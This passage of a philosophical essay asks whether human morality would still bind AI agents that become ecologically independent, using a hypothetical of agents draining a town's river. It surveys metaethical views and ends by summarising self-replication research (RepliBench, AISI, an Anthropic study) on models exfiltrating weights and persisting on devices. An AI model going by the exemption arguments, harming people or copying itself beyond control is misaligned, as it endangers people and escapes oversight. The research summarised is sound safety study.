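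The other answer is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured those who could see predators. Street treats this tracking account as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, parents who felt they had a reason to feed their children fed them, and the children survived. This explanation doesn't require the parents to have been right about the reason. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of realism does not need tracking but faces a different Darwinian dilemma.

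Many realists, including Enoch, prefer a "third-factor" reply. Enoch's version assumes that survival is usually good. Selection favoured attitudes that helped people survive, so people came to value survival and much that promotes it. If the assumption is true, their beliefs will often match the moral truth, even though neither produced the other.

The obvious objection is that this reply assumes survival is good, when the dispute is about whether people can trust such moral beliefs. Realists can answer that nobody can show eyesight to be reliable without relying on the senses at some point. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing, but creatures with very different values could give it too. The agents at the river could assume that computation is good, point out that their history favoured attitudes that promote computation, and conclude that their own moral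 beliefs are reliable. The third-factor reply explains how humans could be right if their basic values are right, but it does not help to decide between human values and the agents' values.

### What the dilemma means for agents with another history

If Street is right, realists should give up the idea that moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes. On the view she prefers, an agent's reasons follow from its own evaluative attitudes, once it has corrected its mistakes and inconsistencies. Agents whose attitudes gave no weight to human life would then have no reason to spare the town. This view is closer to the claim about AI than Kant's or the realists' views are, but it makes reasons depend on an agent's attitudes rather than on its independence from humans. Agents that learned from human writing to care about human life, and still cared after they became independent, would still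 have a reason to leave the river alone. An AI system that never cared about humans would have had no such reason even while it depended on them for everything.

The consequences of realism depend on which reply to Street succeeds. If evolution and moral truth are unrelated, the norms bind both humans and AI systems, but neither has good reason to think it knows what they are. Either a human who condemned the diversion or an agent that defended it might be right by luck.

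If the tracking account is right, the agents could have learned moral truths from human writing, as a student learns geometry from a textbook. Later generations might lose this knowledge if their new surroundings did not reward it, but they would still do wrong by draining the river.

The third-factor reply suggests that AI systems are more likely than humans to be ignorant of some moral norms. Human ancestors who ignored pain tended to die of their injuries, so if pain is bad, selection pushed people towards noticing something that matters. A population of machines selected for fast copying might value its own continuation, perhaps rightly, but lack a similar history of selection for noticing pain. Its members could then be bound by a norm they had little chance of discovering. This ignorance may excuse them from blame, as it may excuse the islanders of North Sentinel, but it would not make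 violating the norm permissible.

### Harm to the victim

Many people who doubt that there are moral facts make an exception for pain. Utilitarians take pain to be both a fact and a value, since anyone in agony seems to know at once that it is bad. This suggests an argument that starts from the victim. Thirst is bad for whoever suffers it, and that is a reason to prevent it. Neither claim depends on who caused the thirst, so the harm an agent does is the same whatever ecological system the agent belongs to.

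Interests include more than avoiding pain. If the agents sedated everyone in the town before the wells ran dry, nobody would feel thirsty, but the people would still lose lives they wanted to continue.

Korsgaard disagrees with the utilitarians about what pain is. She thinks a sensation is painful largely because of the urge to fight it, which is why lying down or taking a tranquilliser can help even though the sensation remains. On her view, pain is an animal's perception that it has a reason to change its condition, and that reason comes from a threat to the animal. A hungry animal has a reason to eat because it will die if it doesn't. Yet she agrees with the utilitarians that animals count morally. If either account is right, an agent can wrong a being of a different kind.

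An egoist can accept that thirst is bad for the townspeople and still say that only they have a reason to prevent it. The usual answer, as in Korsgaard's example of the tormentor, is to ask him how he would like it if someone did that to him.

AI agents that had never suffered could not reason in this way from their own case. They would have to learn from other beings that pain is bad, as a colour-blind driver learns from others which traffic light is red. The driver still has to stop, and he also wants to avoid a crash, but the agents might not care about pain even after they had learned what it was.

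### Whether a separate ecosystem is a relevant difference

Defenders of the claim need to explain why harm should matter less when the one who causes it and the one who suffers it belong to different ecological systems. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, offer an argument that can be used to test their explanation:

(1) If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them.

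(2) There could be AI systems that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.

(3) So there could be AI systems that deserve as much consideration as humans.

Schwitzgebel and Garza ask what humans would owe to AI systems with human-like thought and feeling. Premise (1) applies equally to what such systems would owe to humans. If the agents at the river give weight to one another's interests but none to the townspeople's, they also need to point to a relevant difference.

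Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties can make a direct difference to moral status. On this view, where an agent gets its spare parts makes no direct difference, because it is neither psychological nor social. If two agents had the same memories, feelings and relationships, but one got its parts from a factory run by humans and the other from a factory run by robots, it would be very odd if people were allowed to torture the second but not the first.

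A human case supports the same conclusion. Suppose settlers on Mars learn over several generations to grow their own food and make their own air, and then stop trading with Earth. They would be more separate from Earth than the agents are from the town. Yet hardly anyone would think that people on Earth could poison the settlers' air without wronging them. If a defender of the claim replies that the settlers are protected because they are human, then species, rather than ecological separation, determines who is protected.

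The defender has a better chance with social properties, which Schwitzgebel and Garza take to include membership of a community. If sharing an ecological system is a way of belonging to a community, leaving it might change what the parties owe one another. Some duties do depend on membership, such as a town's duty to give its residents, but not tourists, a vote in its elections. But a tourist's claim not to be killed is as strong as a resident's, and the claim about AI concerns norms of that basic kind. Schwitzgebel and Garza also allow that past relationships can matter, and argue that people who create human-like AI would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents have special duties to their children. That reason for special duties would remain after the agents became independent.

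In their second argument, Schwitzgebel and Garza suppose that surgeons replace a person's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same work. If no single replacement affects the person's rights, the wholly artificial being that results has the same rights as the original person. Someone could similarly argue that if replacing one human supplier with a machine never changes what the agents and the town owe each other, then replacing all of them doesn't either. A defender can again answer that the norms weaken by degrees.

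That answer fits some moral concepts better than others. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) explain in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that reasons can be stronger or weaker, whereas right and wrong do not come in degrees. So the agents' reasons to spare the town could weaken gradually as they replaced their suppliers, but at some point draining the river would have to change from wrong to not wrong. The defender then has to explain why the weakened reasons no longer outweigh the agents' need for cooling, even though the people in the town would lose exactly as much as before.

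A follower of Thomas Hobbes could reject the whole approach. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine one who says that humans and alligators owe each other nothing, and that visiting aliens would do no wrong by killing us before dealings between us had created a contract. This is close to Gauthier's position and has the same difficulty with foxes and isolated peoples. Even if it is right, it does not obviously help the agents, because they had dealings with human suppliers for years.

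### Who can be bound

A change of ecology can release the machines at the river from human ethics only if they were moral agents to begin with. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) gives the example of Tommy, who destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did wrong depends on what Tommy is, since we judge a gust of wind, a giraffe and a human differently.

Semler distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, which can also be held accountable for what they do. A ten-year-old who takes a neighbour's bicycle, for example, might act wrongly without being fully accountable. Semler argues that neither kind of agent has to be conscious, so AI systems could in principle be moral agents. She thinks the systems available when she wrote were not, because they lacked mental states and so could not act intentionally, and because they were not responsive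 enough to moral reasons and had too little moral understanding.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion. They describe a standard view on which a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements. A bear that steals food from campers acts with a purpose but is not to blame, because it does not meet these conditions. Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, because their makers fix their objectives in advance. This reasoning seems to rule out agency in bacteria too, since a bacterium did not choose its goals either. Like Semler, however, they do not rule out that future AI systems could be moral agents without being conscious.

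Engineers often use a much looser definition. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss one that counts anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent, and they point out that many systems trained by reward would qualify. They treat this definition as a stipulation that is useful for designing safer machines. The agents at the river would be moral agents under it, but that would not show that they had any duties, since even very simple systems can do harm.

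For Formosa and colleagues, a fully autonomous agent must be able to set its own goals and to examine and revise its values, and these values must be its own. They compare current AI systems to people raised under strong oppression, whose values others have imposed on them. If the agents at the river became able to question what their makers had trained into them, they might meet these conditions for the first time after their makers had gone. Human ethics would then start to apply to them at about the time when, according to the claim, it stops.

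Separation could instead cause the agents' descendants to lose the ability to weigh reasons, if selection favoured machines that are fast and use few resources over ones that deliberate. Moral norms would then stop binding them, just as they stop binding a person with advanced dementia. But the norms would lapse because the machines had lost this ability, and they would lapse equally for machines that lost it while humans still supplied and repaired them. A self-sufficient population that could still deliberate would remain bound.

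### Bound but unmoved

One argument for the claim is that AI systems in their own ecology would develop goals in which human norms play no part, so those norms would not bind them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports the premise about goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could excel at all three and have calculating more digits of pi as its only final goal.

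The second half does not follow, because a norm can bind an agent that it does not move. Kant says that commands make sense only for a will that does not always follow reason. Korsgaard similarly distinguishes the authority of reflection from its power, since people often fail to do what they have concluded they ought to do. If a norm bound only the agents it moved, nobody could knowingly break one. So the fact that an agent wants only to calculate pi doesn't show that it may drain a river to do so.

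Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can hold even if moral facts exist. He says that even if fully understanding those facts would motivate anyone, a system might plan superbly while lacking the capacity to understand them fully. However, such a system may not be a moral agent. By Semler's standard, moral norms would not bind a machine wholly unable to respond to moral reasons. The thesis therefore covers some systems that recognise that draining the river is wrong and drain it anyway. It also covers systems that cannot recognise this, which would be dangerous even though they violated no norm that binds them.

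It may be hard to tell from outside whether a system is a moral agent. An AI agent could write an excellent essay on Kant because it had learned what such essays contain, and still open the sluice gates and flood the town. If it is a moral agent, the townspeople would be right to say it wronged them, but it may not want to stop.

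## The case that humans may judge by human standards whoever is judged

The townspeople could be right to say that the agents wronged them even if morality is entirely a human product. French surveyors based the metre on the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and astronomers now use it to measure Jupiter. Similarly, a moral standard could come from human life and still apply to agents outside it, because whoever makes the judgment supplies the standard.

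Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, distinguishes normative moral relativism from moral judgment relativism. Normative moral relativism is the thesis that different agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. A demand is ultimate if no further demand explains why the agent is subject to it. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both may be subject to the same demand to follow local law and custom. Moral judgment relativism is the thesis that a moral judgment tacitly refers to the speaker, or to some other person, group or set of norms.

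The claim about AI is a case of the first thesis, because it exempts the agents at the river from demands that bind humans. People who think the judge supplies the standard need to accept at most the second thesis.

### Attitudes towards outsiders

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans instead of describing moral facts. On their view, a townswoman who says "They had no right to do that" expresses an attitude towards what the agents did. People can disapprove of Nero, who died nearly two thousand years ago, without his sharing their disapproval or needing anything from them.

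In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard treats judgments about what someone ought to do as plans, including plans for situations the planner will never face, such as being Caesar at the Rubicon. The townswoman can likewise plan what to do if she were a river agent with a plant to cool, but she has to plan for being the agent as it is, perhaps with no aversion to killing. Expressivism permits her to plan to spare the town even then, in which case she thinks the agent ought to spare it. It also permits her to plan to do whatever the agent's own aims recommend, in which case she has come to accept something like Street's view that reasons depend on the agent's attitudes.

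Gibbard's earlier book, *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), is harder to apply to the agents. On its account, an act is wrong, roughly, if it makes sense for whoever did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. The town's resentment may make perfect sense, but it is less clear what it means for guilt to make sense for a machine that cannot feel any.

Many people suspect that expressivism makes morality depend on what people happen to feel, so that cruelty would be fine if everyone enjoyed it. Blackburn's answer is part of what he calls quasi-realism, the project of accounting for much of what realists say within an expressivist framework (Berker 2020, *Quasi-Dependence*). He points out that "if we all enjoyed kicking dogs, kicking dogs would be fine" is itself a moral claim. It expresses a willingness to let people's enjoyment decide whether cruelty is acceptable, and most people are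 unwilling to do that. They think the dog's pain makes the kick wrong.

The same treatment works on premise (1), that moral norms have force only among beings that share an ecological system. For an expressivist, this premise is a moral opinion, which metaethics cannot establish. Someone who accepts it accepts that whether a wrongdoer may ruin a town depends on his supply chain, and the townspeople can reject that view.

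Peter Geach pressed a technical objection to expressivism in the 1960s. A person can say "If draining the river is wrong, then selling the agents pumps is wrong too" without disapproving of either, so "wrong" in that sentence seems to express no attitude. Expressivists have proposed several explanations of such sentences and the inferences people draw from them, but philosophers still dispute whether any of these explanations works. The objection would apply equally to judgments about human conduct, so it gives the agents no special exemption.

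The agents could express their own attitudes and say that towns ought to make way for cooling plants. An expressivist will reply that the agents are mistaken, and in saying so she will be taking a side. She doesn't think there is a neutral position from which to settle the disagreement.

### The pebble-sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tells a parable about a species, perhaps biological or synthetic, that cares above all about arranging pebbles in correct heaps. Its members cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader gradually realises that a correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 8 and 9 are incorrect. A heap of 1,957 is also incorrect, though less obviously, because 1,957 is 19 times 103.

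In Yudkowsky's parable, some of the pebble-sorters expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to build correct heaps. A reader commented that people are intelligent enough to see that a heap of 8 is incorrect, yet they don't devote their lives to pebbles. Machines might likewise understand the human standard and not care about it.

In other posts from the same summer, including *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues that "should" refers to what human values pick out, things like life, happiness, freedom and fairness, weighed as people would weigh them on reflection. On this view, if a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, people would start doing cruel things, but cruelty would not become right, because "right" would still refer to what human values pick out now. The pebble-sorters' word "correct" refers to primeness in the same way.

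Suppose some humans want to build a hospital with stones from a heap of thirteen. A pebble-sorter says it is correct to leave the heap as it is, and a human says it is right to build the hospital. Both statements are true, since thirteen is prime and the hospital will save lives. They are compatible, like calling the same box heavy and blue, though the human and the pebble-sorter may still fight over the stones.

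If the agents at the river had always been like the pebble-sorters, their word for what they value might truly apply to the diversion, and the townspeople could still be correct to call it wrong, without adding "for us". On Yudkowsky's account, the diversion is wrong without qualification, just as thirteen is prime even for people who have no interest in primes.

Yudkowsky and the expressivists therefore agree that humans may condemn the agents, but they differ on whether the agents who defend the diversion and the humans who condemn it actually disagree. An expressivist says they do, because their attitudes clash. On Yudkowsky's account, they want incompatible things but are talking about different subjects. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for accounts like Yudkowsky's with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants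 use "right" and "wrong" to guide action and assign blame, as humans do, but different properties govern their use of these words. Horgan and Timmons think most people would say that these inhabitants disagree with us about what is right. If so, expressivism gives the more natural description of a quarrel between humans and AI agents.

The agents also differ from the pebble-sorters because they learned English from humans. If one of them says in English that the diversion is not wrong, "wrong" presumably means what it meant in the human texts the agent learned from, so on Yudkowsky's account the statement is false. Over many generations apart from humans, the agents might come to use "wrong" to mean something like "wasteful of electricity". They could then say truly that the diversion was not "wrong", but they would not be contradicting humans who say it is. Similarly, English speakers once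 used "meat" for food of any kind, and those who called bread "meat" were not disagreeing with us about what bread is.

Yudkowsky's account depends on human values agreeing enough for humans to mean the same thing by "should". Humans disagree about freedom and fairness, and it is unclear how much of this disagreement would survive reflection. If much of it did, some humans might mean different things by "should", as humans and the pebble-sorters do. Nearly all humans, however, would say their values rule out leaving a town to die of thirst.

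### Harman's visitors from space

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman imagines beings from outer space who have no concern at all for human life. The fact that an act would injure a human gives them no reason to avoid it. He thinks it would be odd to condemn them by saying that they ought not to injure us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. In his view, we would still resist them and think of them as terrible enemies.

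Lomasky (1979) explains in *Harman's Moral Relativism* that Harman restricts his relativism to what he calls inner judgments. These have the form "P ought (or ought not) to have done A" or "it was right (or wrong) of P to have done A". Harman holds that such a judgment implies that P had reasons to act differently, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. The visitors have no such reasons, so an inner judgment about them implies something false.

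Harman analyses the moral "ought" as a relation among an agent, a type of act, a set of considerations and the agent's motivating attitudes. Saying that someone ought to keep a promise means that certain considerations and the person's attitudes support keeping it more than any alternative. The relevant attitudes are intentions to keep to an implicit agreement, on the understanding that others intend to keep to it too. Harman uses this agreement to explain why most people think the duty not to harm others is much stronger than the duty to help them. Everyone gains from an agreement against harm, but the rich and strong would give more help than they received, so they agree only to a weak duty to help.

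If the agents at the river were as indifferent as the visitors, Harman's account would sort what people might say about them as follows.

| Judgment | On Harman's account |
|---|---|
| "It was wrong of the agents to divert the river." | Out of place |
| "The agents ought not to have diverted it." | Out of place, if "ought" is the moral one |
| "It is terrible that the wells failed." | Stands, as a judgment of the outcome |
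| "The agents are monstrous." | Stands, as a judgment of what they are like |
| "The agents ought to have built upstream, where the water is colder." | Stands, as advice that serves their own aims |
| "We ought to blow up the dam." | Stands, if the speaker and the audience share the reasons for it |
| "It was wrong of the company to leave them running." | Stands, if its managers shared the agreement |

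So on Harman's view, the townspeople can still condemn the agents in many terms, and they have every reason to defend themselves. The only thing they can't do is reproach the agents the way one person reproaches another who ought to have known better. His view does not make the diversion morally neutral.

Much of Harman's evidence is about how sentences sound. He thinks it sounds odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. A critic can reply that the sentence is true and sounds odd because it is far too mild. Harman answers that a similar sentence about Stalin, whose crimes were also enormous, sounds less odd, because we can imagine that Stalin had reasons of a kind we share and acted against them. Not everyone will hear the difference, and the oddness of a sentence is weak evidence that it isn't true.

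In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman describes asking his students whether it would be wrong for invulnerable Martians to harm people, if the Martians do not care about human beings "and have no reason whatsoever to refrain" from harming them. He takes "no" as a sign that a student is intuitively a relativist. But Harman stipulates that the Martians have no reason to refrain, as well as that they don't care. Kant would deny that any rational being could lack such a reason. A student who says "no" may only be accepting Harman's stipulation.

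Harman's account, unlike an appeal to species or childhood, can explain how human norms could stop applying to agents that they once bound. While the agents worked with human suppliers, they may have intended to keep to an understanding with humans. If they gave up that intention after they became self-sufficient, they would lose the reasons that inner judgments imply, and it would no longer be wrong *of them* to take the river. But the change of intention would release them, and independence would at most have prompted that change. Agents that learned to make their own lubricant but still intended to keep the understanding would still be bound. A human who gave up the intention would also be released. Harman accepts this and gives the example of a contented professional killer for Murder, Incorporated, who was brought up to respect only members of the organisation. Harman thinks it would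 be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill his next victim. Readers who think the killer does wrong will also think the agents do wrong if they take the river.

Harman also describes a "projectivist" way of speaking, in which a relativist judges by her own moral framework as if it were the only one. She could then call the diversion wrong, much as an expressivist would, and admit when asked that the agents do not share her framework.

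### Which side are you on?

Bernard Williams defends the human point of view in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture he gave late in life. Many people think it makes a basic moral difference whether a creature is human, and some philosophers call this a prejudice like racism or sexism. In his own summary, in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says these philosophers are deeply mistaken and are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

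Williams means that critics take "human beings matter more" as a claim about what matters to the universe, and object that humans have no special importance to it. Williams agrees, but then there is no cosmic standard by which all suffering counts equally, either. As Grau explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams needs only the more modest claim that human beings "matter more to us".

A racist could say the same about his own race. Grau reports Williams's answer that racists and sexists have offered justifications that don't hold up, while most people who favour human beings have never offered a justification of that kind. For them, that someone is human is already a reason to help.

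This answer shows that the two attitudes have had different histories, but a racist could stop offering justifications and simply declare his loyalty. In teaching notes on the lecture, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, Hettinger objects more generally that people who deny that humans matter more also judge from a human point of view, so the lack of a cosmic one favours neither side. The question of which group loyalties are acceptable remains. Grau defends Williams against related complaints by Julian Savulescu, including that species membership is arbitrary.

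Williams imagines aliens who are wise, fair-minded and much better informed than humans, and who conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might be persuaded. Williams thinks the right question to ask them is "Which side are you on?" The agents at the river might similarly argue that the cooling plant will support a million flourishing agents, many more than the town's population. On Williams's view, a townsman would not have to help the agents dig, even if he could find no flaw in their argument.

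Loyalty to humans gives the townspeople a reason to defend humans, but it doesn't show that the agents have done wrong. A soldier can be loyal to his country without thinking every enemy soldier is a criminal. An agent could just as well appeal to other agents' loyalty by asking which side they are on.

Williams also held that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something he already cares about. He discusses a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive to stop. Williams says others can call the man selfish, hard and brutal, but can't truly say that he has a reason to treat her better. He would presumably take the same view of wholly indifferent agents, which would make his position similar to Harman's. On this view, the townspeople could call the agents brutal, but couldn't truly say that the agents had a reason to act differently.

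Bernard Williams does not treat the boundary of "us" as permanent. Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), a blog post, quotes the last line of his summary, where he says that we must start from what we care about and "consider who might belong with 'us'". AI agents that had worked beside people for years might have come to belong, and might cease to belong after they left. People might then be willing to do less for them, but could still call them brutal, just as they can strangers and enemies.

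### Moral status and shmoral status

Williams starts from what humans already care about. Shamik Dasgupta asks whether anything makes one set of ethical concepts the right one to use, and concludes that nothing does. He made the argument about AI in a 2020 draft, *The Meta-Ethics of AI*, and his example is an imagined AI system called Hal. It runs roughly as follows:

(1) People developed concepts such as moral status while dealing with familiar beings, mainly humans and other animals.

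(2) Hal is unlike those beings, and a community could use concepts that classify it differently.

(3) Hal's peers might use the concept of "shmoral status", which guides their treatment of others as moral status guides ours but applies to different beings.

(4) When humans talk about moral status and Hal's peers talk about shmoral status, both can speak truly.

(5) So humans and Hal's peers each have to choose which concept to live by.

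(6) Nothing outside them makes one choice correct.

Suppose moral status belongs to whatever can suffer, and shmoral status to whatever can carry out a hundred-year plan. If the agents at the river can do that and individual humans can't, the agents can correctly say that the diversion harmed nobody with shmoral status. The townspeople can also correctly say that it killed many beings with moral status. So far the case is like that of the pebble-sorters. Dasgupta adds that people who notice the two concepts can ask which should guide their lives, and he thinks this question has no right or wrong answer.

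People can choose their concepts, but not the facts. Once they use the concept of moral status, they can't decide by vote whether the townspeople have it, just as a country can choose between miles and kilometres but not how far apart two cities are.

By 2024 much of the draft had become *Practical Nihilism*, a paper forthcoming in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*. In it, Dasgupta draws the more general conclusion that no answers to questions about what to do, who to be or what to value are right or wrong, and that all ways of living are on a par. Unfamiliar machines make the choice of concepts easier to notice, but on this view humans faced the same choice before machines existed.

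### The ardent realist's reply

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund uses "ardent realism" for the view that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. An ordinary moral realist could accept that there are truths about moral status, but those truths are not enough for an ardent realist, because there may be equally solid truths about a rival concept, "shmoral status".

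She might say that the term "moral status" marks a real division in the world, the way "gold" does but "gold or brass" doesn't. Philosophers often call such divisions joints, which explains the subtitle of Dasgupta's draft, *Are Machines Beholden to Normative Joints?* Anyone who lived by shmoral status would then be making a mistake even if everything they said were true, like a chemist who refused to distinguish gold from brass.

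Another option is to deny that there could be two such concepts. Perhaps any concept that a community uses to settle how to treat others refers to the same property, solely because of that use. If so, the agents who say that the townspeople lack shmoral status are making a false claim about moral status. This would also explain the intuition that the twins on Moral Twin Earth disagree with us. But the ardent realist would have to explain why using a concept to guide action should determine what it refers to, when humans and the agents apply it so differently.

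In a 2017 paper on normative authority, Dasgupta developed the objection that marking a real division would not give a property any authority over us. Chemists have a reason to distinguish gold from brass because they want to explain how metals behave. It isn't clear why someone deciding how to live should want her concepts to match a division in reality. If the ardent realist says that she *ought* to want this, Hal's peers can reply that they *shmought* to want something else, and the original dispute remains unresolved.

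The ardent realist could insist that her concepts are the objectively correct ones. Dasgupta (2023), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, argues that this doesn't help, because objectivity is itself a normative notion. In his view, it involves "primitive normativity", meaning normative properties that can't be reduced to natural ones, and he thinks there are no such properties. Ardent realists think there are, so his argument will persuade only people who already doubt that they exist.

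Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, reaches a similar conclusion without denying realism. He argues that even if people know many mind-independent truths about what they ought to do, that knowledge does not settle what to do. Someone could know that she ought to spare the town and that she shmought to divert the river, and still have to decide what to do.

A realist can answer that this last question is confused. If a woman has concluded that, all things considered, she ought to spare the town, it is hard to see what is left to ask about whether to spare it. Asking what she ought to do was already her way of deciding. Clarke-Doane and Dasgupta have to maintain that what one ought to do and whether to do it remain different questions even for someone who has considered everything. The dispute with the ardent realist depends largely on whether they are right.

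### Whether a free choice releases the agents

Even if Dasgupta is right, his argument can't explain why human norms should stop applying to the agents when they learn to make lubricant, because it doesn't depend on ecology. Hal's peers could have used the concept of shmoral status while humans still supplied their electricity, and a human mining firm could adopt it tomorrow. If the availability of another concept left the agents free to abandon human ethics, it would leave the firm free to do so too.

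The free choice of concepts is also a problem for the defender, who wants to say that the agents really owe the town nothing and that townspeople who think otherwise are mistaken. On Dasgupta's view, someone who uses ordinary moral concepts can truly say that the agents wronged the town, and nothing outside her makes those concepts the wrong ones to use. His argument implies that no answer is uniquely correct, including Kant's and the defender's.

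The townspeople could still replace their concept of wrongness with one that applies only among beings that share an ecological system. Its one advantage would be to save them from reproaching machines that don't care. But they can stop reproaching the machines when it's useless without giving up the concept, as people do when they stop arguing with a drunk. And after the wells have failed, they have little reason to want a narrower concept.

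## Could AI systems come to have an ecological system of their own?

The claim about AI also depends on premise (2), that AI systems could form a separate ecological system. The agents in the river example have one only by stipulation. To judge whether real AI systems could form one, we need to know what separation would consist of. Roden's work on disconnection gives the most detailed account of this.

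### The Wide Human

People depend on technology even for abilities that seem to belong to their own minds. Adults can divide large numbers only because someone taught them written numerals and long division. Technology depends on people too, and a city or a financial market needs them much as an animal needs its vital organs. Roden calls this network of people and their technologies the Wide Human. Something belongs to the network as long as it relies on the network for its own continued functioning and contributes to the network's operations to some degree. Domesticated animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes therefore count as "wide humans", while only members of *Homo sapiens* are human in the narrow sense.

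The network has also changed human biology. Roden cites the view that dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk, so early herders altered their descendants' bodies without meaning to. He infers that humans have long been partly a product of technology, and that their successors could come from any part of the network, including parts with no biology at all. He therefore replaces biological descent with "wide descent", which he defines in two clauses:

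(1) Whatever a part of the Wide Human brings about through a technically mediated process is a wide human descendant.

(2) Whatever a wide human descendant brings about through such a process is also a wide human descendant.

The definition is recursive because clause (2) applies to its own results. Human engineers built the first river agents, so those agents fall under clause (1). Clause (2) covers every generation the agents have built since.

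A wide descendant need not be human in either sense. According to the disconnection thesis, it is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has. Roden calls such things "feral" because they can function and replicate outside the human network. His thesis defines the posthuman, and he doesn't claim that going feral releases anyone from a norm.

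Some other philosophers draw the boundary using an essence, such as rationality, that all humans share and posthumans would lack. Roden objects that essences play no part in the best scientific explanations of how living things arose. Nicholas Agar proposed that posthumans would be people so enhanced that they could no longer interbreed with everyone else. Roden answers that this test doesn't apply to things that don't reproduce sexually. It also has the timing problem that affects any boundary drawn around a species. Roden's boundary avoids this problem because an agent can start inside the network and later leave.

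But the boundary doesn't match premise (1) exactly. Suppose a descendant of the river agents moves into the town and takes a job at the waterworks, running on the town's electricity. It is still posthuman by descent, but it now depends on the human network and contributes to it, so premise (1) would make human norms apply to it again. A defender therefore has to look at an agent's present connections and ignore its ancestry.

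### Tests of independence

Roden said in 2013 that the AI of the time did not qualify, because humans had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it. He also thought that disconnection could happen slowly and by degrees, as when one species splits off from another, and that it could remain partial. So it helps to test for several kinds of independence separately:

(1) Energy: the systems collect their own power.

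(2) Hardware and repair: they make and mend their own machines, including chips.

(3) Reproduction: they produce new working systems.

(4) Selection: their copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others without people choosing which.

(5) Purposes: they pursue aims that humans did not set.

A population could be self-sufficient without selection, but selection would give it traits that nobody chose. The test of purposes comes from a later paper, Roden's *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), which restricts disconnection to agents because otherwise every discarded phone would become posthuman when it lost its human use. To count as an agent, a system need only maintain itself. Roden measures its "functional autonomy" by how well it can exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things in turn.

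### Power, chips and repair

The AI systems of late 2026 fail the energy and hardware tests. Their data centres run on electricity from grids and generators that people build, fuel and repair. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, and those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. No group of machines has made such a chip without human workers.

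Powering itself is probably easier for a system than repairing or reproducing itself. The space probe Voyager 1 has run for more than four decades on its own plutonium, but few people would call it an ecological system, since it can't replace a worn part or build another probe.

An independent population of AI systems might not need the best chips. If useful AI models can run on cheap devices, the manufacturing they depend on could be much simpler than today's. But even the chip in a television box requires mines, refineries and clean rooms.

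None of this shows that premise (2) is false. Living things are material systems that gather energy, repair themselves and reproduce, and no known law of physics prevents non-biological systems from doing the same. But Roden argues that only a working prototype can show for certain that an imagined technology is feasible, and nobody has one for a self-sufficient AI population.

### Copying software and making machines

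For an AI system to reproduce, someone or something has to copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and provide a machine to run the copy on.

Research on AI self-replication has concentrated on whether models can copy themselves. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used 86 tasks to test whether AI models could obtain resources, take a model's weights from its developer, copy themselves onto other computers and remain there. They judged that none of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results for seven models, which did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud providers' interfaces, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep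 their access. AISI cautioned that a model that passed every component test might still be unable to complete the whole process.

If replication took ten steps and a model had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reported newer results on 12 October 2026 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They looked at small models and cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman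 predict that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate.

One important simplification was that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. If the critics are right about the set-up, the devices were more like extensions of that model than copies of it. The forecast could still come true, since the objection is only about what Anthropic has demonstrated.

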